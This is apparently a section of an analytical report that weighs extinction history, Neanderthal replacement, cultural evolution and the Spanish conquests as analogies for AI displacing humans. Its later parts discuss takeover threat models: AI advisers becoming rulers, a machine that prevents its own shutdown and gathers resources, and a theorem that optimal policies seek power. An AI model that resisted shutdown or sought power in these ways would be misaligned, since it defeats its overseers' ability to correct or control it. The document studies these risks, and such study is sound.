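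The case for climate as the cause in Australia rests on a slow drying of the continent that began about 400,000 years ago. According to Sandom and colleagues, Wroe and Field argued in 2006 that this drying had killed off many of the large animals in stages before people arrived. Archaeologists have found no sites in Australia where people killed these animals, although such sites are common on other continents. The main evidence against climate as the cause again comes from dung fungi, which declined steeply about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable. In northeastern Australia, the decline came after people had arrived and before the vegetation changed. Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2016 study, *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*. But estimates of when people reached Australia range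 from 72,000 to 44,000 years ago, so the extinctions match human arrival much less closely than in New Zealand.

Humans were probably the main cause of the losses worldwide, though climate may have contributed to some of them. How humans caused them is less certain. Sites where people killed large animals in South America span about 10,000 years, which conflicts with an older theory that hunters swept across the Americas and wiped these animals out almost at once. Most of these extinctions may have been more like the slow decline of the 10,000 animals than the rapid extinction of the moa.

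### What made a species vulnerable

Most species have survived so far. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of how close species are to extinction. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) reported that in July 2019 the list included 873 extinctions since 1500 among 105,732 species, or 0.8 per cent. By July 2026 the list covered 175,909 species. The number of recorded extinctions would have had to double in seven years to reach 1 per cent of that total, and the July 2026 update added only 15 species, most of which had died out decades earlier.

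These counts are too low, because species can disappear before anyone describes them. Three of the Australian marsupials that IUCN added in 2026 received their scientific names only in 2023, at least 58 years after anyone last recorded them. The counts also begin in 1500, long after mammoths died out. Many surviving species are also in a poor state. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported that 28 per cent of assessed species were threatened with extinction, and the share was the same in 2026. The numbat, another Australian marsupial, survives on about 0.04 per cent of the land it once occupied.

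Large size was the best predictor of extinction among ice age animals, probably mainly because large animals breed slowly. A female elephant has one calf every few years, so even light hunting can kill more elephants than are born. Island animals were also vulnerable, because many had evolved without large predators and did not flee or fly. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* reports that 88.9 per cent of the mammals unique to the Mediterranean islands disappeared around the time hunter-gatherers settled there. Animals that depended on other species were at risk too, as large scavenging birds and dung beetles died out along with the animals that had fed them.

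The traits that make a species vulnerable to extinction depend on what is killing it. The mammals that cats and foxes wiped out in Australia were mostly small and medium-sized, because those are the right size for them to catch. The snail of Lake Pețea was tiny, but it was vulnerable because it lived in only one lake.

Intelligence did little to protect a species. Elephants and their relatives are among the most intelligent land animals, and they lost an unusually large share of their species, while insects lost very few. Humans surpass beetles in intelligence by more than they surpassed mammoths, but they had little reason to hunt beetles. Human intelligence also can't explain why Africa kept most of its large animals and the Americas did not, since the same human species lived in both places. Sandom and colleagues offer three possible explanations: African animals had evolved alongside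 humans, the most vulnerable had died out earlier, or disease kept human numbers down.

Some of the worst invaders had no intellectual advantage over their victims, and one of them, the chytrid fungus, has no brain. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of its native forest birds. In 1918 a ship ran aground off Lord Howe Island, east of Australia, and black rats came ashore. Five kinds of native bird died out in the years that followed. The cane toad, which people introduced to Australia in 1935, poisons animals that eat it. Discover Wildlife's *IUCN Red List update* reports that Mitchell's water monitor, a native lizard that preys on the toad, has declined by 97 per cent in some areas.

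A defender of the comparison with AI could reply that people carried most of these invaders, and that modern humans, unlike any snake or rat, have killed off large animals in deserts, forests and grasslands on several continents. Neanderthals and other earlier humans also hunted large animals, but their spread caused no extinctions on the same scale. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger populations and better technology of *Homo sapiens*. This difference is the strongest sign in the record that capability matters, although population and technology are not the same as individual intelligence.

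Humans have some of the traits that made other species vulnerable. They are large, breed slowly, and have never faced a more capable rival. But they live on every continent, eat almost anything, and number more than eight billion, which would make them far harder to eradicate than the moa.

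## Why did the Neanderthals disappear?

Neanderthals were a human species that lived in Europe and parts of Asia for more than 300,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of the spread of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) through Europe. Their disappearance is the closest known case of one intelligent species replacing another, so it is a good test of the claim that greater intelligence gives a species control.

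The dates are uncertain because the remains are close to the age limit of radiocarbon dating, where slight contamination can make a bone look much too young. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes small groups of Neanderthals still living in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago. The two species overlapped in Europe for at least 2,600 years and perhaps for 7,000, according to Live Science. Modern humans had also arrived earlier without staying. Archaeologists found a modern human child's milk tooth about 54,000 years old in a cave in France's Rhône valley. UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* notes that layers left by the two species alternate there.

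Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together. People with ancestry from outside Africa carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA (range 1 to 4 per cent), according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*.

### Competitive exclusion

Many explanations of the disappearance rely on competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that two species living on exactly the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely. A limiting resource is whatever runs out first, such as game in winter. The principle follows from a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s:

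d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + *α*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × (1 − (*N*₂ + *α*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the population sizes of the two species, *t* is time, and d*N*₁/d*t* and d*N*₂/d*t* are the rates at which the populations change. *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which each species would grow with unlimited room. The carrying capacities *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of each species that the land could support without the other. The competition coefficient *α*₁₂ measures how much one member of the second species slows the growth of the first, compared with one more member of the first species. *α*₂₁ measures the reverse effect. In the simplest case, a coefficient is 1 if the species use exactly the same resources and 0 if they share none.

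Suppose the land could support 1,000 of the first species or 900 of the second. If their needs overlap completely, both coefficients are 1, and whether each species grows depends only on their combined population. The second species stops growing when the total reaches 900 and shrinks above that, while the first keeps growing until the total is 1,000. The second species therefore shrinks until none are left.

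If their needs overlap by half, both coefficients are 0.5. The populations stop changing when *N*₁ + 0.5*N*₂ = 1,000 and *N*₂ + 0.5*N*₁ = 900, which gives about 733 of the first species and 533 of the second. They coexist because each species now limits its own growth more than it limits the other's.

| Both coefficients | Capacity for first species | Capacity for second species | Final numbers |
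|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 and 0 |
| 1 | 901 | 900 | 901 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 900 | 733 and 533 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 900 | 1,800 and 0 |

In all these cases, the second species survives only if *K*₂ is greater than *α*₂₁*K*₁. If the two species' needs overlap completely, the first species wins even if its carrying capacity is larger by only one individual. If their needs overlap by half, its carrying capacity must be at least twice as large. The overlap in needs can therefore matter more than the size of the advantage.

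Exclusion can also be very slow. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) uses data on living hunter-gatherers to estimate that a hunter-gatherer population could grow by about 0.8 per cent a year. At that rate, if the two species in the first case start with equal numbers, the second shrinks by less than 0.1 per cent a year and takes nearly 8,000 years to fall to its last member.

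### Competition with modern humans

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the needs of Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped. Banks and colleagues combined the locations of dated archaeological sites with climate simulations to map where each species could have lived in three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. In the first two periods, the maps overlapped broadly. In the third, the climate became milder, and they projected that Neanderthals could have spread if they had kept their way of life. Instead, the Neanderthals' range shrank to Mediterranean regions while modern humans expanded. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition with modern humans drove the Neanderthals extinct. But only five Neanderthal sites represent the third period, and none of the three tests of that projection was statistically significant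 at the usual 5 per cent level.

A newer study with similar methods, *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026), found less overlap and subtle differences in the habitats the two species preferred. Burke and colleagues doubt that competition for resources was the main reason the Neanderthals disappeared. They think modern humans may have played a more active part in western Europe, where they moved into the Neanderthals' best regions. In both studies, habitat maps are only a rough guide to competition, since two groups in one valley may hunt different animals.

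In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann modelled both populations on a computer and could reproduce the extinction realistically only by making modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. He suggested better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems or higher birth rates as possible advantages, according to Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020). Immunity has nothing to do with intelligence, and higher birth rates may not either.

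*Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* (Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo, November 2026) simulated bands of both species moving around Europe as the food supply changed. The model produced the extinction without any such superiority. Neanderthals usually survived if modern humans remained few, but their risk of extinction rose steeply as modern humans multiplied and spread. When earlier cold spells emptied a region, neighbouring Neanderthals had resettled it, but now modern humans occupied the empty land, which cut the remaining Neanderthal bands off from one another.

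Modern humans in this model could still reach population densities about 25 per cent higher than Neanderthals, according to Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026). In the Lotka–Volterra equations, this would be a higher carrying capacity, whatever its cause. The two simulations of the same event differ on whether modern humans had to be better at finding food, so neither can settle the question.

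### Small numbers and isolation

Vaesen and colleagues asked whether Neanderthals could have died out even without competition. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, so that neither species had an advantage, and followed populations of 50 to 5,000 for up to 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone endangered only groups of about 50. The greater danger was an Allee effect, in which a population grows more slowly when it is sparse, for example because people struggle to find partners. The model uses the formula

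*E* = *p* × *N*/(*N* + *A*)

where *E* is the share of women who give birth in a year, *p* is that share when numbers are no obstacle, *N* is the size of the population and *A* is the strength of the Allee effect. With *p* at 0.33, *N* at 1,000 and *A* at 301, the share falls to about 0.25, so the average gap between births grows from three years to four. This was enough to wipe out the population in all ten runs. Gaps of four years are common among living hunter-gatherers, but nobody has measured *A* for Neanderthals.

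An even simpler model by Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman gave neither species an advantage and assumed that only one could survive. In the model, modern humans kept arriving from Africa, which made them more likely to be the survivors. Neanderthals died out within 12,000 years in most runs, as Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017) reports.

Genetic studies confirm that there were few Neanderthals. In 2024, Joshua Akey's team of geneticists at Princeton lowered their estimate of the effective population, roughly the number of breeding individuals, from 3,400 to 2,400, according to UNIAN. The full population was larger; Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate of 5,000 to 70,000.

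However, small populations alone do not explain the timing. If Neanderthals had a 10 per cent risk of dying out in every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving for 360,000 years was only about 2 per cent. If the risk was much lower, their disappearance just as modern humans spread through Europe would be a remarkable coincidence. Vaesen and colleagues accept that the newcomers may have hastened their extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them.

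The Neanderthals may also have become more vulnerable late in their history. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten newly sequenced Neanderthals with 49 others, using DNA inherited only from the mother. Nearly all late Neanderthals in Europe descended from a single lineage that spread from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, after an earlier cold period had killed off the rest. Their effective population then fell sharply between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago. The senior author, Cosimo Posth, suggests in Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* that low genetic diversity made them less able to survive further shocks, but he does not think their extinction had a single cause. The decline coincided with both the arrival of modern humans and a fall in the food supply, so its date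 does not show which was responsible.

### Climate and disease

Climate change probably weakened the Neanderthals without being enough to wipe them out. They had already survived several ice ages. In 2026 simulations by Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues, climate change emptied whole regions but caused complete extinction in fewer than 2 per cent of runs, according to Discover Magazine's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction*. In a separate model of Spain and Portugal, described in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, cold periods greatly reduced the population but wiped it out only if it was already fragile.

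Modern humans may have brought diseases to which Neanderthals had no immunity. *Living on the edge* (Degioanni et al., 2019) argues that an epidemic does not fit the archaeological record, because if disease had cut infant survival by 10 per cent, Neanderthals would have disappeared much faster than the record suggests. Neanderthal groups also lived so far apart that an infection might have killed one without reaching the next. The paper makes a similar argument against violence as the main cause.

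In their model, a drop of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children led to extinction in under 2,000 years, and a drop of 0.4 per cent led to extinction in about 10,000. Archaeologists could hardly detect such a small change from bones and tools, which helps explain why so many causes remain plausible.

### Absorption by interbreeding

Some researchers think modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals rather than replacing them. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* that modern human genes would replace almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years if small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal populations. This would happen even if neither set of genes had any advantage.

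That is longer than most estimates of the overlap in Europe. Akey's team did find signs of earlier interbreeding, 200,000 to 250,000 years ago and again 100,000 to 120,000 years ago, before the last wave 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. But these were separate episodes, and the calculation requires a continuing flow of newcomers. Absorption was probably only part of the reason the Neanderthals disappeared. To the extent that it was, "extinction" is misleading, because some Neanderthals have living descendants.

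### Were Neanderthals less intelligent?

Researchers have not established that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans. Neanderthals made sophisticated tools, decorated their bodies and probably buried their dead, though their language may have been simpler. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* notes growing evidence that they used symbols and complex technology, and argues that this complicates the explanation that modern humans simply outcompeted them.

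Some researchers on each side of the dispute accuse the other of ideological bias. The archaeologist João Zilhão considers Neanderthals and modern humans cognitively indistinguishable, and blames Victorian ideas of progress for claims to the contrary. Thomas Wynn and colleagues believe the cognitive differences were large enough for natural selection to act on, and accuse the other side of putting social justice theory before science. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) asked 216 respondents, mostly academic researchers, to rate possible causes of the disappearance from 0 to 6, and found no link between their answers and their attitudes to social hierarchy.

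Population size had the highest average score, 4.44, while a cognitive advantage of modern humans averaged only 2.19. As a group, competitive advantages averaged 2.40, behind environmental causes at 3.08 and demographic ones at 3.41. This ranking understates support for competition, because the group score averages over several different advantages. Someone who considered a social advantage decisive and gave it a 6, but gave the other four advantages a 0, would have a group score of 1.2. Social advantages on their own averaged 3.19, about the same as climate. Respondents also disagreed widely about the cognitive advantage, despite its low average.

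Even a clear difference in technology would not prove a difference in individual intelligence. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. In the model, a larger population develops a richer culture, and a richer culture lets the land support more people. A group could therefore outcompete another because it was larger or had inherited better tools, even if its members were no more intelligent.

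### Neanderthals and the argument about AI

The Neanderthals' fate supports the fear that a newcomer can displace even an intelligent, adaptable and long-established species. In most explanations, modern humans played some part in the disappearance but, as with the moa, none requires a plan to exterminate anyone. If the process took thousands of years, Neanderthals may never have known they were being replaced.

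The Neanderthals' disappearance does not support the premise that the more intelligent species wins, because several models produce the same outcome without any difference in intelligence. If larger and better-connected populations were enough to displace the Neanderthals, AI systems might be able to displace humans without being more intelligent. People can copy software quickly, and the copies can exchange information faster than any human group.

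Humans today are far more numerous and better connected than the Neanderthals were, but it is less clear how much their needs would overlap with AI's. Modern humans wanted the same game and shelter as Neanderthals. AI does not need food, but it might need the land and energy that people need. Even a small overlap would not guarantee safety. If each AI system took only a tenth of what one person needs, then under the Lotka–Volterra equations people would still go extinct once the world could support ten times as many AI systems as people. But the equations leave out laws, defences and the ability to switch a competitor off.

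## Do humans dominate because they are more intelligent?

Humans could not dominate other species without their intelligence, but intelligence alone does not explain their power. Much of that power comes from cooperation among very large numbers of people and from cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. Over the past 10,000 years, the human population has grown from a few million to more than eight billion without any increase in brain size.

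### The case for intelligence

AI Impacts uses conflicts over land to support the premise that intelligence explains human dominance. When people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it. Strength can't be the reason, because gorillas are stronger than people. The obvious difference is the brain, which is about three times as large in humans as in the great apes. A brain that size uses so much energy that evolution is unlikely to have produced it without a large benefit. Only humans have language, mathematics and science, and people had to invent nearly everything they use to control animals, from pit traps to electric fences.

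*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations of what humans' larger brain does. The first is that it makes humans better at every kind of thinking, with more memory, faster learning and longer-range planning. The second is that humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and that children use these skills to learn everything else. If the second is right, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

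### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an adult had demonstrated. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

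| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Recognising which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. The gap was by far the widest in learning by watching, the ability that cumulative culture depends on most.

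Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of tests could have produced different results. The children also did better on physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause before acting, so the special human ability may be understanding unseen causes, including other people's thoughts. Humans ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. However, earlier studies had found no significant effect of using a human partner, and the children were shyer than the apes.

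A bigger limitation is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with much more mature animals. Adult humans would do far better on the physical tasks, and the study can't show how much of that improvement comes from culture and how much from a maturing brain. Learning from others is itself a cognitive ability, so the results suggest which part of human intelligence matters most, not that intelligence doesn't matter.

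### Knowledge that no one could work out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success to culture more than to individual brainpower. He told Harvard Magazine (2023) that humans spread around the world by adapting their tools to each place, such as kayaks and harpoons in the Arctic, whereas ants did it by splitting into 14,000 species. A 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Henrich, *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, gives the example of marooned European explorers, who regularly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the foragers but lacked their knowledge. Some of that knowledge, such as the ten steps that keep cassava from poisoning people with cyanide, is very hard to discover by trial and error.

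Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model of how such skills grow or disappear. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *z* is the average skill, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, *β* is how much the copies vary, *N* is the number of people learning from one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill grows faster in larger groups because they are more likely to include someone exceptionally good.

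Suppose *α* is eight times *β* for a difficult craft such as making fishing nets. Among 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.87*β* per generation, but among 800 it falls by 0.74*β*. A group needs about 1,670 learners to maintain the craft. For an easier craft, where *α* is only six times *β*, it needs about 230 learners. A group can therefore lose its most difficult skills while improving its simpler ones, even if its members remain just as intelligent.

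### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich used the model to explain the technology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Henrich estimated that only about 800 people at a time were learning any one craft.

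He rejected the harsh climate as an explanation because the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the colder southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reply that archaeologists know of only one kind of artefact that the Tasmanians gave up, the bone point, which was easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes they kept making. Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. Only two of the eight studies they considered adequate tests found that larger populations had more complex technology. One of these, *Population size predicts technological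 complexity in Oceania*, found simpler fishing technology on islands with fewer people, but it covered only ten groups.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that learning mostly from parents slows the change in skill but does not alter the number of learners a craft needs. They say several of the studies that did not support the model counted only local populations, even though these groups were in close contact with their neighbours and could learn from them. Laboratory experiments with groups of different sizes support the model, and Henrich and his colleagues consider Tasmania only one example among many.

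Tasmania is weak evidence for the cultural account, but the account does not depend on it. The critics dispute the effect of population size and suggest that dangerous environments or specialised work may explain why some societies have more complex tools. None of these explanations relies on differences in individual intelligence. Intelligence probably explains why humans have cumulative culture and chimpanzees have very little, but not why people today have so much more power over other species than people had 50,000 years ago.

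### Objections to the premise

Elephants don't dominate moths, despite being more intelligent, but this is a weak objection because the two species want almost none of the same things, so elephants have little to gain. A stronger objection is that leopards hunt chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are more intelligent. Someone who thinks humans dominate because of their intelligence could reply that intelligence brings control only once a species has enough of it for cumulative culture. But humans have already passed that threshold. A more intelligent AI would have an advantage over humans like the one humans have over chimpanzees only if there were another threshold, or if extra intelligence kept bringing much more power. The animal record can't show that either is true.

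The calculator example is a problem only for a very loose definition of intelligence. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo starts from the computer scientist Shane Legg's definition, the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and distinguishes systems that people have optimised for each task from systems that can understand new tasks with little or no specific training. A calculator doesn't meet Legg's definition and can't learn a new task. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler objects that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. A bright child learns quickly but can't yet do much, while an expert may do a job superbly without learning anything new. A broad collection of expert systems could therefore be very useful even if it couldn't cope with unfamiliar situations, such as human resistance.

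Others besides Kelly deny that intelligence is a single scale on which an AI could rank above humans. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is an all-purpose power that could solve any problem if a machine had enough of it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that human intelligence depends on common sense, emotions and desires that engineers can't simply separate from it.

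These critics are right that a single score hides a great deal, as the tests on children and apes show. But the danger depends on whether AI would be ahead in the abilities that bring power, and its present weaknesses may not last. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker complained that voice assistants could not understand a request for music players "without a camera", but today's chatbots can.

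Humans are also the only species to have gained this much control, so their success can't establish a general rule. One reply is to look at shifts of power between human groups, which provide many more cases. These cases can show how much control a group can gain from other advantages, but not that greater intelligence brings control, because the groups did not differ in intelligence.

### Cortés and Pizarro

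*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the Spanish conquests in the Americas to argue that an AI could take over the world from a weak starting position. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, but the next year the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out and inflicted heavy losses on them. In 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, and captured the city.

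Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the emperor Atahualpa had some 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed him, collected a huge ransom in gold and executed him anyway.

Kokotajlo does not think weapons alone explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of conquest, and that Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés. Kokotajlo presents this explanation as a guess and says he is not a historian. It fits the cultural account well, since people pass such experience on to one another.

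Disease may have mattered more. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final siege and killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had succeeded the captive emperor. An epidemic may also have killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. After readers raised the point, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but he withdrew that suggestion after reading three history books. His best evidence that disease was not essential is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513 without an epidemic to help him. But Afonso had better ships and more support from home, and he was trying to hold ports, not conquer empires.

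Historians also object to the story that a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire. Matthew Restall has argued that local allies did much of the fighting and that the conquest took far longer than the legend suggests. Kokotajlo's own figures support both points. At most about one in 80 of the attackers at Tenochtitlán were Spanish, and Inca resistance lasted until 1572. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs.

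Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes, but some expeditions ended in disaster. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four survived. Their weapons and experience were of little use without food and reliable allies.

The conquests therefore show that a small group can gain control by taking sides in other people's conflicts, but not that it can overpower millions of people by itself. Kokotajlo applies this to AI by imagining a war between groups of humans in which the winners rely on AI advisers that end up as the real rulers. He does not explain how the advisers would take power from the people they had helped.

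### Could AI benefit from culture too?

The cultural account makes AI less frightening in one respect. A single brilliant machine would be competing with the accumulated knowledge and labour of billions of people. If it had to run a mine or a chip factory, it might be almost as helpless as a marooned explorer, because much of the practical knowledge involved is not in textbooks.

AI systems draw on human culture from the start. Companies train them on a large share of what people have written, so they begin with more recorded knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime. They can also benefit from numbers in ways that humans can't, because a copied AI has all of the original's skills at once, while a human expert needs years to train an apprentice, who may never become as good. *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles* quotes Ngo, who expects groups of AIs to be the usual form of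 superintelligence because duplicating an AI is easy and useful.

In Henrich's model, perfect copying would reduce both *α* and *β* to zero, so skills would never decline but would never improve either, because improvement requires variation. If many copies tried different methods and the others could adopt the best one without loss, *α* would be zero but *β* would not, and skill would grow in a group of any size. This only illustrates the possible advantage, since Henrich did not design the model for machines.

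Growth in numbers could reinforce the effect. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe a cycle of growing population and improving technology, like the one in Gilpin and colleagues' model of the Neanderthals. A population of AI systems would still need chips and electricity, but it could go through this cycle much faster than humans, who need about two decades to raise each generation. The cultural account therefore weakens the premise about individual intelligence but gives another reason to worry about AI, even if no single system is more intelligent than a capable person.

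Humans could read and use much of what AI systems discovered, an advantage that gorillas never had. The AI systems might also fail to cooperate. *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles* points out that an AI might put its own goals at risk by duplicating itself, since it could not fully predict what the resulting group would do. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well enough to win even while competing with one another, as the Spaniards did against the Aztecs and Incas. The Aztecs and Incas failed to exploit the Spaniards' quarrels, but people could set one AI system to watch another.

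## Would an advanced AI have reason to compete with humans?

An advanced AI with no desire for power could still come into conflict with humans if resources and freedom from interference helped it reach whatever goal it had. Researchers disagree about how strong this incentive would be.

### The drive to dominate

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to rule. In their view, that wish comes from instincts shaped by natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even among animals, they add, intelligence and dominance are only loosely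 linked. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species fight over females, so LeCun and Zador suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Pinker made the same objection in his conversation with Russell for the Future of Life Institute. He relies on the philosopher David Hume's distinction between what someone wants and how well they can get it. He says people who expect AI to treat humans as humans treated the dodo are generalising from one species in which intelligence and dominance "happen to come bundled together". In an earlier essay, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he described this mistake as projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He also denies that every complex system must try to preserve itself. A phone doesn't resist when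 its owner lets the battery run down, and evolution shaped honeybees to protect the colony even though stinging kills them.

LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence does not by itself create a desire for power. But we can't infer much about machines that make plans from a phone's indifference to being switched off, because a phone doesn't make plans. The bee is a better example because its death can serve its goal, though the colony needs live bees for everything except stinging.

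### Survival as a means

The usual reply to LeCun and Pinker is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI without any instinct for survival or power would still seek them as means to its other goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly built them otherwise (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*). In 2012 Bostrom argued more generally that many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.

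Quillette (2026) quotes Russell as saying, "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off first, even though it has no fear of death. It has similar reasons to acquire money, electricity and computing power. People need some of the same land and energy, so such a machine could compete with them without being hostile.

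Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker who expected AI to have a will to dominate. Pinker replied that the other scenarios were just as far-fetched, such as a machine that gives people tumours because its goal is to cure cancer. He said that only foolish engineers would build a powerful system with a single goal and nothing to restrain it, and that a system that ignored all side effects would not be intelligent. Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures. Anything people leave out of that ranking has no weight in the machine's decisions. For example, a machine rewarded only for a factory's output would poison a river to gain one more tonne of steel. Russell said that nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, though many people would be upset if it changed.

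Russell also gave an example of engineers making this kind of mistake. LeCun had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. In the same exchange, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped optimising for clicks because clicks were the wrong objective. Facebook corrected its mistake. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings that would let people solve the problem or restrict further development.

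### A theorem about random goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned instrumental convergence into a mathematical claim. Suppose, as a simple case, that a machine has two possible actions. The first leaves three outcomes open, and the machine can choose among them later. The second leads only to a fourth outcome, being switched off. Nobody knows what the machine values, so suppose that the value of each outcome is drawn at random from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so for three quarters of randomly drawn goals the machine should take the first action and avoid being switched off. If there were 99 other outcomes instead of three, it should do so for 99 per cent of goals.

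The argument also works without random draws. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes, and 18 of them put A, B or C first. Any goal that favours D becomes a goal that favours A if the two outcomes swap values, so goals that favour D can never be a majority. Turner and colleagues prove their general result with swaps like this one.

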